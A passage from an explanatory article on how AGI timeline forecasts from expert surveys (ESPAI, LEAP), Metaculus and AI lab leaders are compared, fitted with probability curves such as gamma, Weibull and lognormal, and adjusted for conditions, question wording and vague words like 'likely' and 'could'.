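Finally, respondents may take FAOL to mean that companies have actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction. RAND made this mistake even though it had the paper to consult, so survey respondents plausibly make it too.

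The AI Futures Project is less charitable, citing the survey's large framing effects as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. That may be true, but carelessness alone would make the answers noisy. It wouldn't explain why FAOL has come out more than 50 years later in every round. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 round still doesn't know why.

### Putting the milestones in order

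Sometimes one can compare forecasts of different events without estimating how far apart the events are. Suppose milestone B can't happen unless milestone A has happened. Then A comes no later than B in every possible future, so for any year *t*,

P(A by *t*) ≥ P(B by *t*).

Each quantile for A, including the median, must therefore be no later than the same quantile for B. If one group gives a later date for A than another group gives for B, the groups really disagree, by at least the difference between the two dates. Hadshar's comparison of the XPT with Metaculus relied on this reasoning.

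Few of these milestones strictly require one another. Metaculus' weakly general system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play, but its first general system doesn't have to play any game, so the "general" milestone could in principle come first. The XPT milestone also included the game, so Hadshar's ranking rests on a sensible judgement about difficulty, not on the milestones' definitions.

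It is harder to tell whether LEAP's or Metaculus's definition is more demanding. A system could meet LEAP's definition without being able to build the model car that Metaculus requires, or it could build the car but fall short of LEAP's definition because it is a poor lawyer. The RAND report argues that platforms' narrow criteria probably make their dates earlier, because narrower targets are easier to reach. In this comparison, however, the robotics test pushes Metaculus's date later.

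HLMI and LEAP's AGI come closer to a clear ranking, with HLMI the harder to meet. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's definition excludes physical tasks and allows AI to fail a tenth of the others and cost up to five times as much as people. An AI that meets the HLMI definition should therefore meet nearly all of LEAP's, unless "human workers" in the HLMI wording means workers well below the 90th percentile.

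So if ESPAI's researchers and LEAP's experts agreed, LEAP's date should be the earlier one. Instead, LEAP's date is about 2057, without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, while ESPAI's is 2042. This suggests about 15 years of real disagreement, minus the time it takes for a company to sell the system and for a majority of the panel to agree that it is AGI.

But the same argument applies to FAOL, which also requires more than LEAP's definition does, and for which the researchers' median is 2098. LEAP's 2057 is earlier, as it should be if the two groups agreed. The comparison therefore shows about 15 years of disagreement or none, depending on which ESPAI question is used. It can't show whether LEAP's experts are more conservative than the researchers until someone explains why the two ESPAI questions get such different answers.

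### Adding a lag

When one milestone normally comes before another, adding the time between them converts a forecast for the earlier one into a forecast for the later one. That time is uncertain, so it needs its own probability distribution.

In July 2026, Metaculus' median forecast for weakly general AI was about two years away, and its median for the first general system was about six. This gap of about four years between the medians doesn't imply that the second milestone typically follows the first by four years.

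An invented forecaster thinks weakly general AI is equally likely to arrive in one, two or nine years. Whenever it arrives, she thinks the first general system is equally likely to follow one, two or five years later. The two waits can add up in nine equally likely ways.

| Years until weakly general AI | General AI 1 year later | 2 years later | 5 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
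| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 11 and 14, so her median for general AI is six years. Her two medians are two and six years, as on Metaculus, but her median lag is two years, not the four-year gap between them. Adding that lag to her first median would give four years instead of six. Medians generally don't add up when the distributions have long tails, although averages do (4 + 2⅔ = 6⅔). Here, a late first milestone delays the total by much more than an early one can bring it forward.

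The result also depends on whether short waits tend to come with short lags. If the one-year wait always comes with the one-year lag, the two-year wait with the two-year lag, and the nine-year wait with the five-year lag, the totals are 2, 4 and 14 years. The median falls to four years, although neither original distribution has changed.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, early arrival tends to go with short lags between milestones. AI improved itself at least as explosively as in the team's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where AI mastered coding by 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, wasn't sure this pattern is right, because AI that arrived later would have more computing power to use.

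A better procedure is to draw a date for the first milestone, draw a lag that is plausible for that date, add them, and repeat this thousands of times. The median of the totals is the adjusted median. It is hard to find a good distribution for the lag. Eli Lifland published something close to one in December 2025, when he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The remaining 40% is for longer lags, which a single "typical" lag would leave out.

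The gap between Metaculus' questions is a poor substitute, partly because it changes over time. It was about 12 years in October 2022, about five in the summer of 2025, about four in July 2026, and just over three by 26 October 2026. It also combines the effects of several differences between the questions. The whole gap can't be used to estimate how much later AGI will be if it must include robotics, because some of it comes from the harder Turing test.

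### Asking everyone the same question

The cleanest approach is to avoid the need for adjustment, as LEAP does by asking all its groups the same questions in the same weeks. On its question about eight-hour software tasks, for example, the public's median was 2037, nine years later than the superforecasters'. Differences in definition or survey date cannot explain that gap.

The obvious gap in this approach is that the people with the earliest dates haven't taken part as a group. Portfolio reports that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies, but it takes the leaders' views from their own statements, which use their own definitions. If these leaders spent ten minutes on LEAP's AGI question, their answers would be more useful than most attempts to adjust their remarks afterwards.

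Even then, people can read the same words differently, as the FAOL question may show. A measured result, like success on eight-hour tasks, leaves less room for this, but it is further from what people mean by AGI. Asking the groups the same question wouldn't make them agree, either. RAND observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

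### What the forecasts assume

Two forecasts of the same event can differ because one is conditional. ESPAI's HLMI date assumes no major disruption to science. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues state this condition in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, as "if science continues undisrupted", but news reports often omit it. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Metaculus sets no condition, so its forecasters should allow for wars, bans and pauses.

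These conditions don't rule out the same events. A war that destroyed chip factories would violate ESPAI's condition, but it wouldn't be a deliberate slowdown. An international agreement to stop training larger models would be a deliberate slowdown, but it is unclear whether ESPAI's respondents would call it a "negative disruption".

The training pauses of 2026 have made a deliberate slowdown a real possibility. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September and that Sam Altman agreed with him. A year-long pause by all the leading companies would violate the AI Futures condition, but a short pause at one company probably wouldn't.

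The middle of AI Futures' range is a 50% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Metaculus gives about a 25% chance of the first general system by March 2028. Setting aside the difference in definitions, AI Futures looks twice as confident as Metaculus.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a slowdown of at least a year begins almost immediately. Such a slowdown would almost rule out AGI before 2028, so the unconditional AI Futures figure would be about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If the chance of a slowdown were 50%, the figure would be 25% and would match Metaculus's.

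The calculation also works in reverse. If Metaculus forecasters assumed a 20% chance of a slowdown, their forecast without one would be 25% ÷ 0.8, or about 31%. The fair comparison is then 40% with 25%, or 50% with 31%, but not 50% with 25%. The 20% is a guess, because Metaculus doesn't ask its forecasters how much of a slowdown they have allowed for in their AGI dates.

A temporary pause matters much less for distant dates. Even a two-year delay that was certain to happen would move LEAP's median only from 2050 to 2052. A permanent ban can have a larger effect because it lowers the probability that AGI ever arrives. A 20% chance of a ban that begins now and holds would move the experts' median from 2050 to about 2057, as does LEAP's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. For a forecaster with a longer tail, the shift could be decades.

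## How do researchers' survey answers become a single date?

Analysts calculate the single date that newspapers report from the ESPAI survey by fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and merging the curves. From the 2023 answers, they have obtained medians of 2047, 2116 and 2073, depending mostly on whether they used the question about tasks (HLMI), the one about occupations (FAOL), or both.

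### Who answers

AI Impacts tries to contact every author from a year's papers at its six venues, and pays respondents about $50 each. Until 2022 it used only two of them, NeurIPS and ICML. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, then fell to 1,580 in 2024. The 2023 round was the largest, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is billed as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The questions in the 2023 round were nearly identical to those in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But the respondents differed, so the median can change between rounds because different people answered as well as because people changed their minds.

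Most researchers invited to take the survey don't respond, and the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many researchers aren't very worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

Grace has several replies to this kind of objection. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known the survey would ask about risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. A response rate near 10% is also normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%.

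The team also checked whether people with a special interest in the subject accounted for the results, by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

That is good evidence about the survey's risk figures, but it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased. Grace reports that people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that they expected HLMI earlier. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts also thinks staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented. These staff plausibly expect HLMI earlier too. Under-representing either group would make the published date too late, but nobody has estimated by how much. Grace says there is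 little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and would treat them as rough estimates.

### One respondent's curve

Every question about timing comes in two forms, and AI Impacts randomly gives each form to half of the respondents. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, people say how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the *fixed-years* form, they give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

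Suppose a respondent named Carla gets the fixed-probabilities form in October 2023. She says that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These are the median answers that actual respondents gave to the three questions.

Carla has said nothing about, for example, the next 10 years. To combine her answers with those of someone who was asked about 10 years, analysts need a curve that gives her probability for every year. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long tail toward late dates. Two numbers determine it: a shape, *k*, and a scale, *θ*. The probability density at *t* years is proportional to

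*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*).

If *F*(*t*) is the resulting probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

[*F*(5) − 0.10]² + [*F*(20) − 0.50]² + [*F*(50) − 0.90]².

The curve that best fits Carla's answers has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. It gives 9.4% within 5 years, 50.3% within 20 and 89.5% within 50, which is very close to what she said. It also gives probabilities she never stated, such as 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40.

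The analysts do this for every respondent and then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If Carla's curve gives 24% by 2033 and two other people's curves give 2% and 70%, the combined probability is 32%. The published median is the year in which this combined probability reaches 50%. Averaging people's own median dates would be useless here because a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents in 2023 who gave a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away, while the median was 70.

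### Asking for years or probabilities

The form of the question strongly affects the answers. Carla's curve represents typical answers to the fixed-probabilities form, so we can compare it with the median fixed-years answers, which Adamczewski reports.

| Time from the 2023 survey | Chance of HLMI on Carla's curve | Median answer in the fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
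| 40 years | 82% | 50% |

The typical researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 when asked for a year, but only by 2063 when asked for a probability. AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from the form of the question.

The format of the question also affects answers about much more concrete milestones. When researchers gave the probability that AI could do the work of a retail salesperson by 2043, their median answer was 50%. When they instead gave the year by which that probability would reach 50%, about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier.

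The published HLMI date of 2047 combines quite different answers from two groups. The fixed-years group's mean probabilities were 18.3% within 10 years, 34.7% within 20 and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% after about 35 years, or around 2059. For the two groups to average 50% in 2047, the fixed-probabilities group must average about 61% by then. Nobody knows which form of the question better reflects what researchers believe, so merging the answers is reasonable, but a survey that used only one form would have reported a noticeably different date.

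Comparing answers to the same form of the question avoids this problem and doesn't require curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for FAOL in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years. The 10% date barely moved, from 2066 to 2063, while the 50% date moved from 2116 to 2093 and the 90% date from 2216 to 2123. So researchers' expectations did move earlier, but mostly because they came to think very late dates were less likely.

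### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and got a combined median of 2073. He made three changes that affect the numbers: he used more flexible curves, took the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean, and combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
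| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original paper gives 2116 for the FAOL median, as does Adamczewski's own text, and he doesn't explain why his table has 2110.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. It fits Carla's answers well, but not everyone's. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in five thousand. This happens because minimising squared differences treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although the second is a much larger change in belief.

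Adamczewski instead used curves that match all three answers exactly. He also tried other standard distributions and a different measure of fit, the log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. None of this made much difference to the combined result. More than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, but most were acceptable. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

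Using **the median instead of the mean** matters much more, though not for the middle date. Suppose five people give FAOL probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90% by some year. The median is 5%, but the mean is about 22% because one confident person pulls it up. The real answers for early years look like this, with many low probabilities and a few high ones, so the median is lower than the mean. For late years the pattern reverses, and the median is higher.

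One can estimate the size of the effect from the dates in the table. Since Adamczewski gives HLMI and FAOL equal weight, combining them with the original method would mean averaging the two original curves. The middle column below is calculated this way, using straight lines between the published dates.

| Year | Combined by the mean (estimate) | Combined by the median (Adamczewski) |
|---|---|---|
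| 2048 | 35% | 20% |
| 2073 | 47% | 50% |
| 2103 | 62% | 80% |

The choice between mean and median hardly affects the probability by 2073, but it changes the probability by 2048 from about one in three to one in five. For someone preparing for the next two decades, this choice matters more than the 26 years between 2047 and 2073.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities in each year or the median of the years at each probability. But for FAOL by 2080 or 2100, he finds one large cluster of people near 0% and another near 100%. With such a split, a few more people in the high cluster can move the median from a low probability to a high one, whereas the mean would change only slightly.

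When Adamczewski analysed the HLMI and FAOL questions separately with his own method, their medians were very similar to the original ones, so combining the two questions explains nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073.

The result also depends on whether each question or each answer gets equal weight, and neither choice is obviously right. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. With the same straight-line approximation, counting each answer once would move the combined median about 12 years earlier.

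### Is it reasonable to combine the two questions?

Adamczewski's main argument is that HLMI and FAOL should logically get the same forecast, so they are two versions of one question. AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, despite the large gap between their answers, so it would be inconsistent not to merge two wordings of the same milestone.

He also worries about selective reporting. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but readers are more likely to hear about the HLMI date of 2047 than the FAOL date of 2116. AI Impacts had raised a similar concern about its own headline number in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which describes the HLMI forecast as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

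On the other hand, the two questions differ in their assumptions and in the questions that precede them, as well as in their wording. Adding the FAOL answers improves the forecast if people answer the HLMI question too casually, but worsens it if the job questions before FAOL, or a misreading of its instructions, make the FAOL answers too late. Until someone finds out why the answers differ, combining them is a way to hedge against both possible errors.

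The 2073 date is also awkward to compare with forecasts from other sources, because it doesn't correspond to either definition. Reporting both medians seems better when there is room. Otherwise, 2073 at least reflects the FAOL answers, which 2047 leaves out.

Instead of a single median, Adamczewski suggests reporting that full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. This range still understates how much individuals disagree. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. The original paper's graph has a much narrower 95% band, which shows how precisely the survey measures the mean. Casual readers could easily mistake it for the range of researchers' opinions.

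### Removing the condition from LEAP's date

LEAP doesn't have ESPAI's problem of two conflicting questions, but its headline date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying 80% by the probability for each date that the Forecasting Research Institute published gives the unconditional probability of AGI by that date.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
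|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between these dates gives an unconditional median of about 2057 and an unconditional 25% date of about 2042, three years later than the conditional 25% date. The published dates only narrow the unconditional 75% date to between 2065 and 2100.

Together, these numbers may not match any one panelist's answers, because the median probability and the median date can come from different people, as they do with these three invented panelists.

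| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Emil | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Farah | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The median answer is 80% in the first column and 50% in the second. Multiplying these medians gives 40%, but nobody in the table thinks the chance of AGI by 2050 is close to 40%, and the median of their actual views is 16%.

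The shortcut would give exactly the right median if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, with those who thought AGI most likely this century also expecting it soonest. The same person would then be in the middle on both. Forecasters probably do tend to answer this way, since someone who thinks AGI is easy to build should give both a high probability and an early date. So 40% by 2050 is a sensible estimate, but the institute could improve it by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

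### Did LEAP's scenario question ask for probabilities?

LEAP's result about rapid AI progress had a more serious problem, and the institute reworded the result in its report and in *Introducing LEAP* after criticism in November 2025. The question described three possible levels of progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

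But the question asked what share of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario was the closest match, not how likely each scenario was. A forecaster can expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still think the chance of rapid progress is much lower than 23%.

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will be so fast that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid". She thinks there is a 90% chance of slower progress, but expects 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" even then, because people will interpret events differently. Her expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%. Reporting her answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress would more than double her real estimate of 10%. The two numbers would be close only if she expected the panel to be nearly unanimous.

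The question also asked which scenario would be the closest match. "Rapid" could be the closest of the three without AI doing everything on the list, so even if the 23% had been a probability, it wouldn't have been the chance of AI producing Pulitzer-worthy novels and new cancer cures.

LEAP's AGI question also relies on the panel's judgement, but it doesn't have this flaw because forecasters estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, rather than the share that will. The forecaster in the example would put the chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid" at about 10%.

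## How can a remark by a lab leader become a probability distribution?

An analyst can take one or more points on the distribution from a remark and assume a curve that passes through them. Most remarks cover only the early part or the middle of the distribution, so the analyst has to supply almost all of the late part. Jack Clark's figures of May 2026 are about as precise as insiders' remarks get. They imply a median within a few weeks of August 2028, but the date by which the probability reaches 90% could be 2030 or 2048, depending on what the analyst assumes about the years after 2028.

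### What each kind of statement fixes

| Wording | What it fixes | What the analyst must add |
|---|---|---|
| "30% by 2027 and 60% by 2028" | Two points on the curve | The shape between and beyond them |
| "50% within three years" | One point, here the median | How wide the distribution is |
| "2026 or 2027" | Roughly where the peak is | How much probability the range contains, and what lies outside it |
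| "AGI in 2029" | One year | Whether it is the median or the most likely year, and the width |
| "Could come as early as 2027" | Some probability by then | A number for "could", and everything later |
| "Our goal is 2028" | Nothing directly | The chance that the company meets its goal, and everything else |

A single probability is most useful when it is 50%, because its date is then the median. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024, while he worked at OpenAI, that a 50% chance of AGI was about three years away, which gives only his median. With any other probability, finding the median requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. In 2018 he had put a 30% chance on human-level AI by 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) suggests that this "maybe" means a median of about 2070. If the chance were the same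 every year, the median would be 2061.

Company goals are the hardest remarks to turn into probabilities. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, but a company might set such a goal whether it thinks its chance of success is 20% or 80%. Unless someone at the company states that chance, a forecaster shouldn't use the goal as a point on a probability curve.

### Clark's figures, step by step

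In *Automating AI Research* (4 May 2026), Clark gives a roughly 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of automated AI research, so converting it to an AGI forecast would also require adding a lag. Clark explains why he doesn't expect this in 2027, but says he would give 30% if pushed for "a 2027 probability". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports this as "30 percent by 2027", which could mean by the start or the end of the year, though the end is much closer to what Clark wrote.

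The end of 2027 was 606 days (1.659 years) after he published, and the end of 2028 was 972 days (2.661 years) after. A curve with two adjustable parameters can pass exactly through both points. The Weibull and the lognormal are two standard choices for waiting times.

**Weibull.** The probability of arrival within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*), so (*t*/*λ*)^*k* = −ln(1 − *F*).

The right-hand side is 0.357 for a probability of 30% and 0.916 for 60%. Dividing one equation by the other removes *λ*:

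(2.661 / 1.659)^*k* = 0.916 / 0.357 = 2.569

*k* = ln 2.569 / ln 1.604 = 2.00

*λ* = 2.661 / 0.916^(1/2.00) = 2.78 years.

For the median, −ln(1 − 0.5) is 0.693, so the wait is 2.78 × √0.693 = 2.31 years. The wait until the 90% date is 2.78 × √2.303 = 4.22 years.

**Lognormal.** Here the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. On any bell curve, the 30% point is 0.524 standard deviations below the mean and the 60% point is 0.253 above it, so they are 0.778 apart:

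*σ* = ln(2.661 / 1.659) / 0.778 = 0.607

*μ* = ln 2.661 − 0.253 × 0.607 = 0.825.

The median wait is e^0.825 = 2.28 years. The 90% point is 1.282 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale, which gives e^(0.825 + 1.282 × 0.607) = 4.97 years.

If "by 2027" means the start of the year, the first wait is 241 days, or 0.660 years, and the same steps give very different curves.

| When the probability reaches 30% | Curve | Median | 90% date |
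|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Weibull | Late August 2028 | July 2030 |
| End of 2027 | Lognormal | Mid-August 2028 | April 2031 |
| Start of 2027 | Weibull | February 2028 | September 2036 |
| Start of 2027 | Lognormal | January 2028 | February 2043 |

The start-of-year reading moves the medians about seven months earlier but the 90% dates six to twelve years later. It puts 30% of the probability in the first eight months and only another 30% in the next two years, so the curve is already flattening, and both formulas extend that flattening into a long tail. It also implies a 30% chance that the event happens in 2026, though Clark says he doesn't expect it that year. The end-of-year curves put that chance between 2% and 6%.

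Other ambiguities matter less. If Clark meant 30% *during* 2027, with another 5% for 2026, the Weibull median moves about a month earlier and its 90% date moves to January 2031. He writes "60%+" in his introduction but "~60%" in his conclusion. Using 65% moves the Weibull's 90% date to February 2030.

The larger problem is the shape of the curve after 2028. On the Weibull curve, the chance that automated AI research arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, rises from 43% in 2028 to 56% in 2029. Clark expects something closer to the opposite. He says that a miss by the end of 2028 would reveal a "fundamental deficiency" in the current approach that would take new inventions to fix. Suppose, for illustration, that the missing invention has the same chance of coming each year if it hasn't come already, with a median wait of ten years. The 40% chance that automated AI research hasn't arrived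 by the end of 2028 would then halve to 20% by the end of 2038 and to 10% by the end of 2048. This would put the 90% date in 2048 and leave the median in August 2028.

If a forecaster gives three points, we can fit a curve to the first two and check how well it predicts the tail. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. A Weibull curve through his first two points, counted from the start of 2026, puts the 90% date in 2042, and a lognormal puts it in 2054. Both dates are decades earlier than his own. Lifland is a careful forecaster, but this is only one person's forecast.

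Fitted curves can also misrepresent a forecaster's early probabilities. In its review of AGI forecasts, Epoch AI fitted gamma curves, the kind used for ESPAI, to each forecaster's stated probabilities. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had given transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted only the last two figures. The resulting curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with his "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch warns that it expects such curves to miss important parts of what people believe.

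### What "likely" and "could" mean in numbers

Most insiders use words instead of percentages. *What is a "likely" amount* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports that people asked to translate "likely" into a number give about 70% on average. Official scales are broadly similar, with "likely" meaning 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 55–80% for US intelligence and 60–90% for NATO. But readers don't reliably follow such scales. When Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when people had the guidelines.

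These translations are for yes-or-no events, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2030. A date is a quantity, and people use "likely" differently for quantities. In six studies with 2,228 participants, Teigen and colleagues found that people call the peak of a distribution "likely" even when it contains little of the probability. In one study, participants saw a bell curve for the cost of a Norwegian road, centred on £110 million. Some completed a sentence about the "likely" costs, and their average range was £87 million to £132 million. Others completed it for the "most likely" costs and gave a range of almost the same width. If the experts' original estimate followed a bell curve, either range had about a 50% chance of containing the true cost.

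"AGI will likely arrive by 2030" suggests a probability of perhaps 55% to 90% by that date, while "AGI will likely arrive in 2030" may only mean that 2030 is the single most likely year.

"Could" and "possible" are even less informative. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), 43 students first translated "it is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours" into a probability, giving an average of 53%. In the main experiment, 50 other people saw charts showing how often outcomes such as different battery lives occurred, and completed sentences of the form "it is possible that the battery will last … hours". Between 73% and 77% chose the highest value on the chart, and most added "up to". In the team's earlier battery example, outcomes that extreme occurred only 5% to 10% of the time.

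A speaker can say "possible" about an outcome with a 10% chance, while a listener takes it to mean a 50% chance. For AGI dates, the early extreme is the striking one, so "could come as early as 2027" may mean no more than a 5% to 10% chance by then. Such a remark gives almost no information about the speaker's median. In December 2025, Lifland could truthfully have said that AI might fully automate coding as early as mid-2027, although his median was five years later.

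This extrapolates from research on batteries, diets and shrinking jeans to executives talking about AGI, and later work weakens it. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) found that people prefer to predict middle outcomes rather than extreme ones, though they still overestimate how likely those outcomes are. Clark's essay is a useful test because it contains both words and numbers. He writes that we "could see" a model train its own successor "within a year or two". The Weibull curve from his probabilities gives 12% after one year and 40% after two, and his "could" also covers smaller, cheaper models, which should come sooner. For an unexplained "could", 5% to 50% seems a fair range.

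Dario Amodei's statements from early 2025 show how much word choice matters. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes two of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In January, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later, he said that the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

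The second statement is unusual because it limits the late end of the distribution. If "almost certainly" means 90% and "most likely" means that the peak falls at the turn of 2026 and 2027, a lognormal curve starting in February 2025 has its median in autumn 2027. It gives a 54% chance by the end of that year, or 61% if "almost certainly" means 95%. An analyst who simply translated "likely" into a number would have written 70%, and one who had heard only "possibly" might have written 10%.

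### Armstrong and Sotala's single dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had to make such choices for predictions going back to the 1950s. They started with a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those to one year. His rules were:

- for a range, take the midpoint, rounded down;
- if the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, take that year;
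- for a group of experts, take the median expert's prediction;
- if the prediction was for partial AI or superintelligence, keep its date unchanged.

The last rule could have biased the dates, but Armstrong found about as many predictions of the weaker kind as of the stronger, and few of either. *AI timeline prediction data* also describes his judgement calls on phrases that no rule clearly covered, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. If someone said it in 2000, the prediction would be coded as 2015, the midpoint, if read as a range, and as 2030 if read as an end date.

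The resulting dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions, 21 of 62, put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. They also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

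Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority as showing whether the predictor was an expert. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by field instead, the groups differed, though the data were very sparse. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism.

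As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who says "within about 100 years", yet the midpoint rule can put their predictions 50 years apart. AI Impacts recorded two dates for each person: the year by which they implied AI was more likely than not, and the year by which they implied it was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. But under this method, someone who says AI will "obviously" exist before the year 3000 gets a date of 3000, although they surely expect it much earlier.

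AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. The median under Armstrong's rules stayed at 2030. Under the new rules, the median was 2037 for "more likely than not" and 2033 for "less likely than not". Removing about a third of the data affected the median less than changing the rules for interpreting the predictions.

Neither method shows how uncertain any individual predictor was. The spread of 95 coded dates shows how much the predictors disagreed, but each of them could have been far more or far less certain than that spread suggests.

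### Is a bare date the median or the most likely year?

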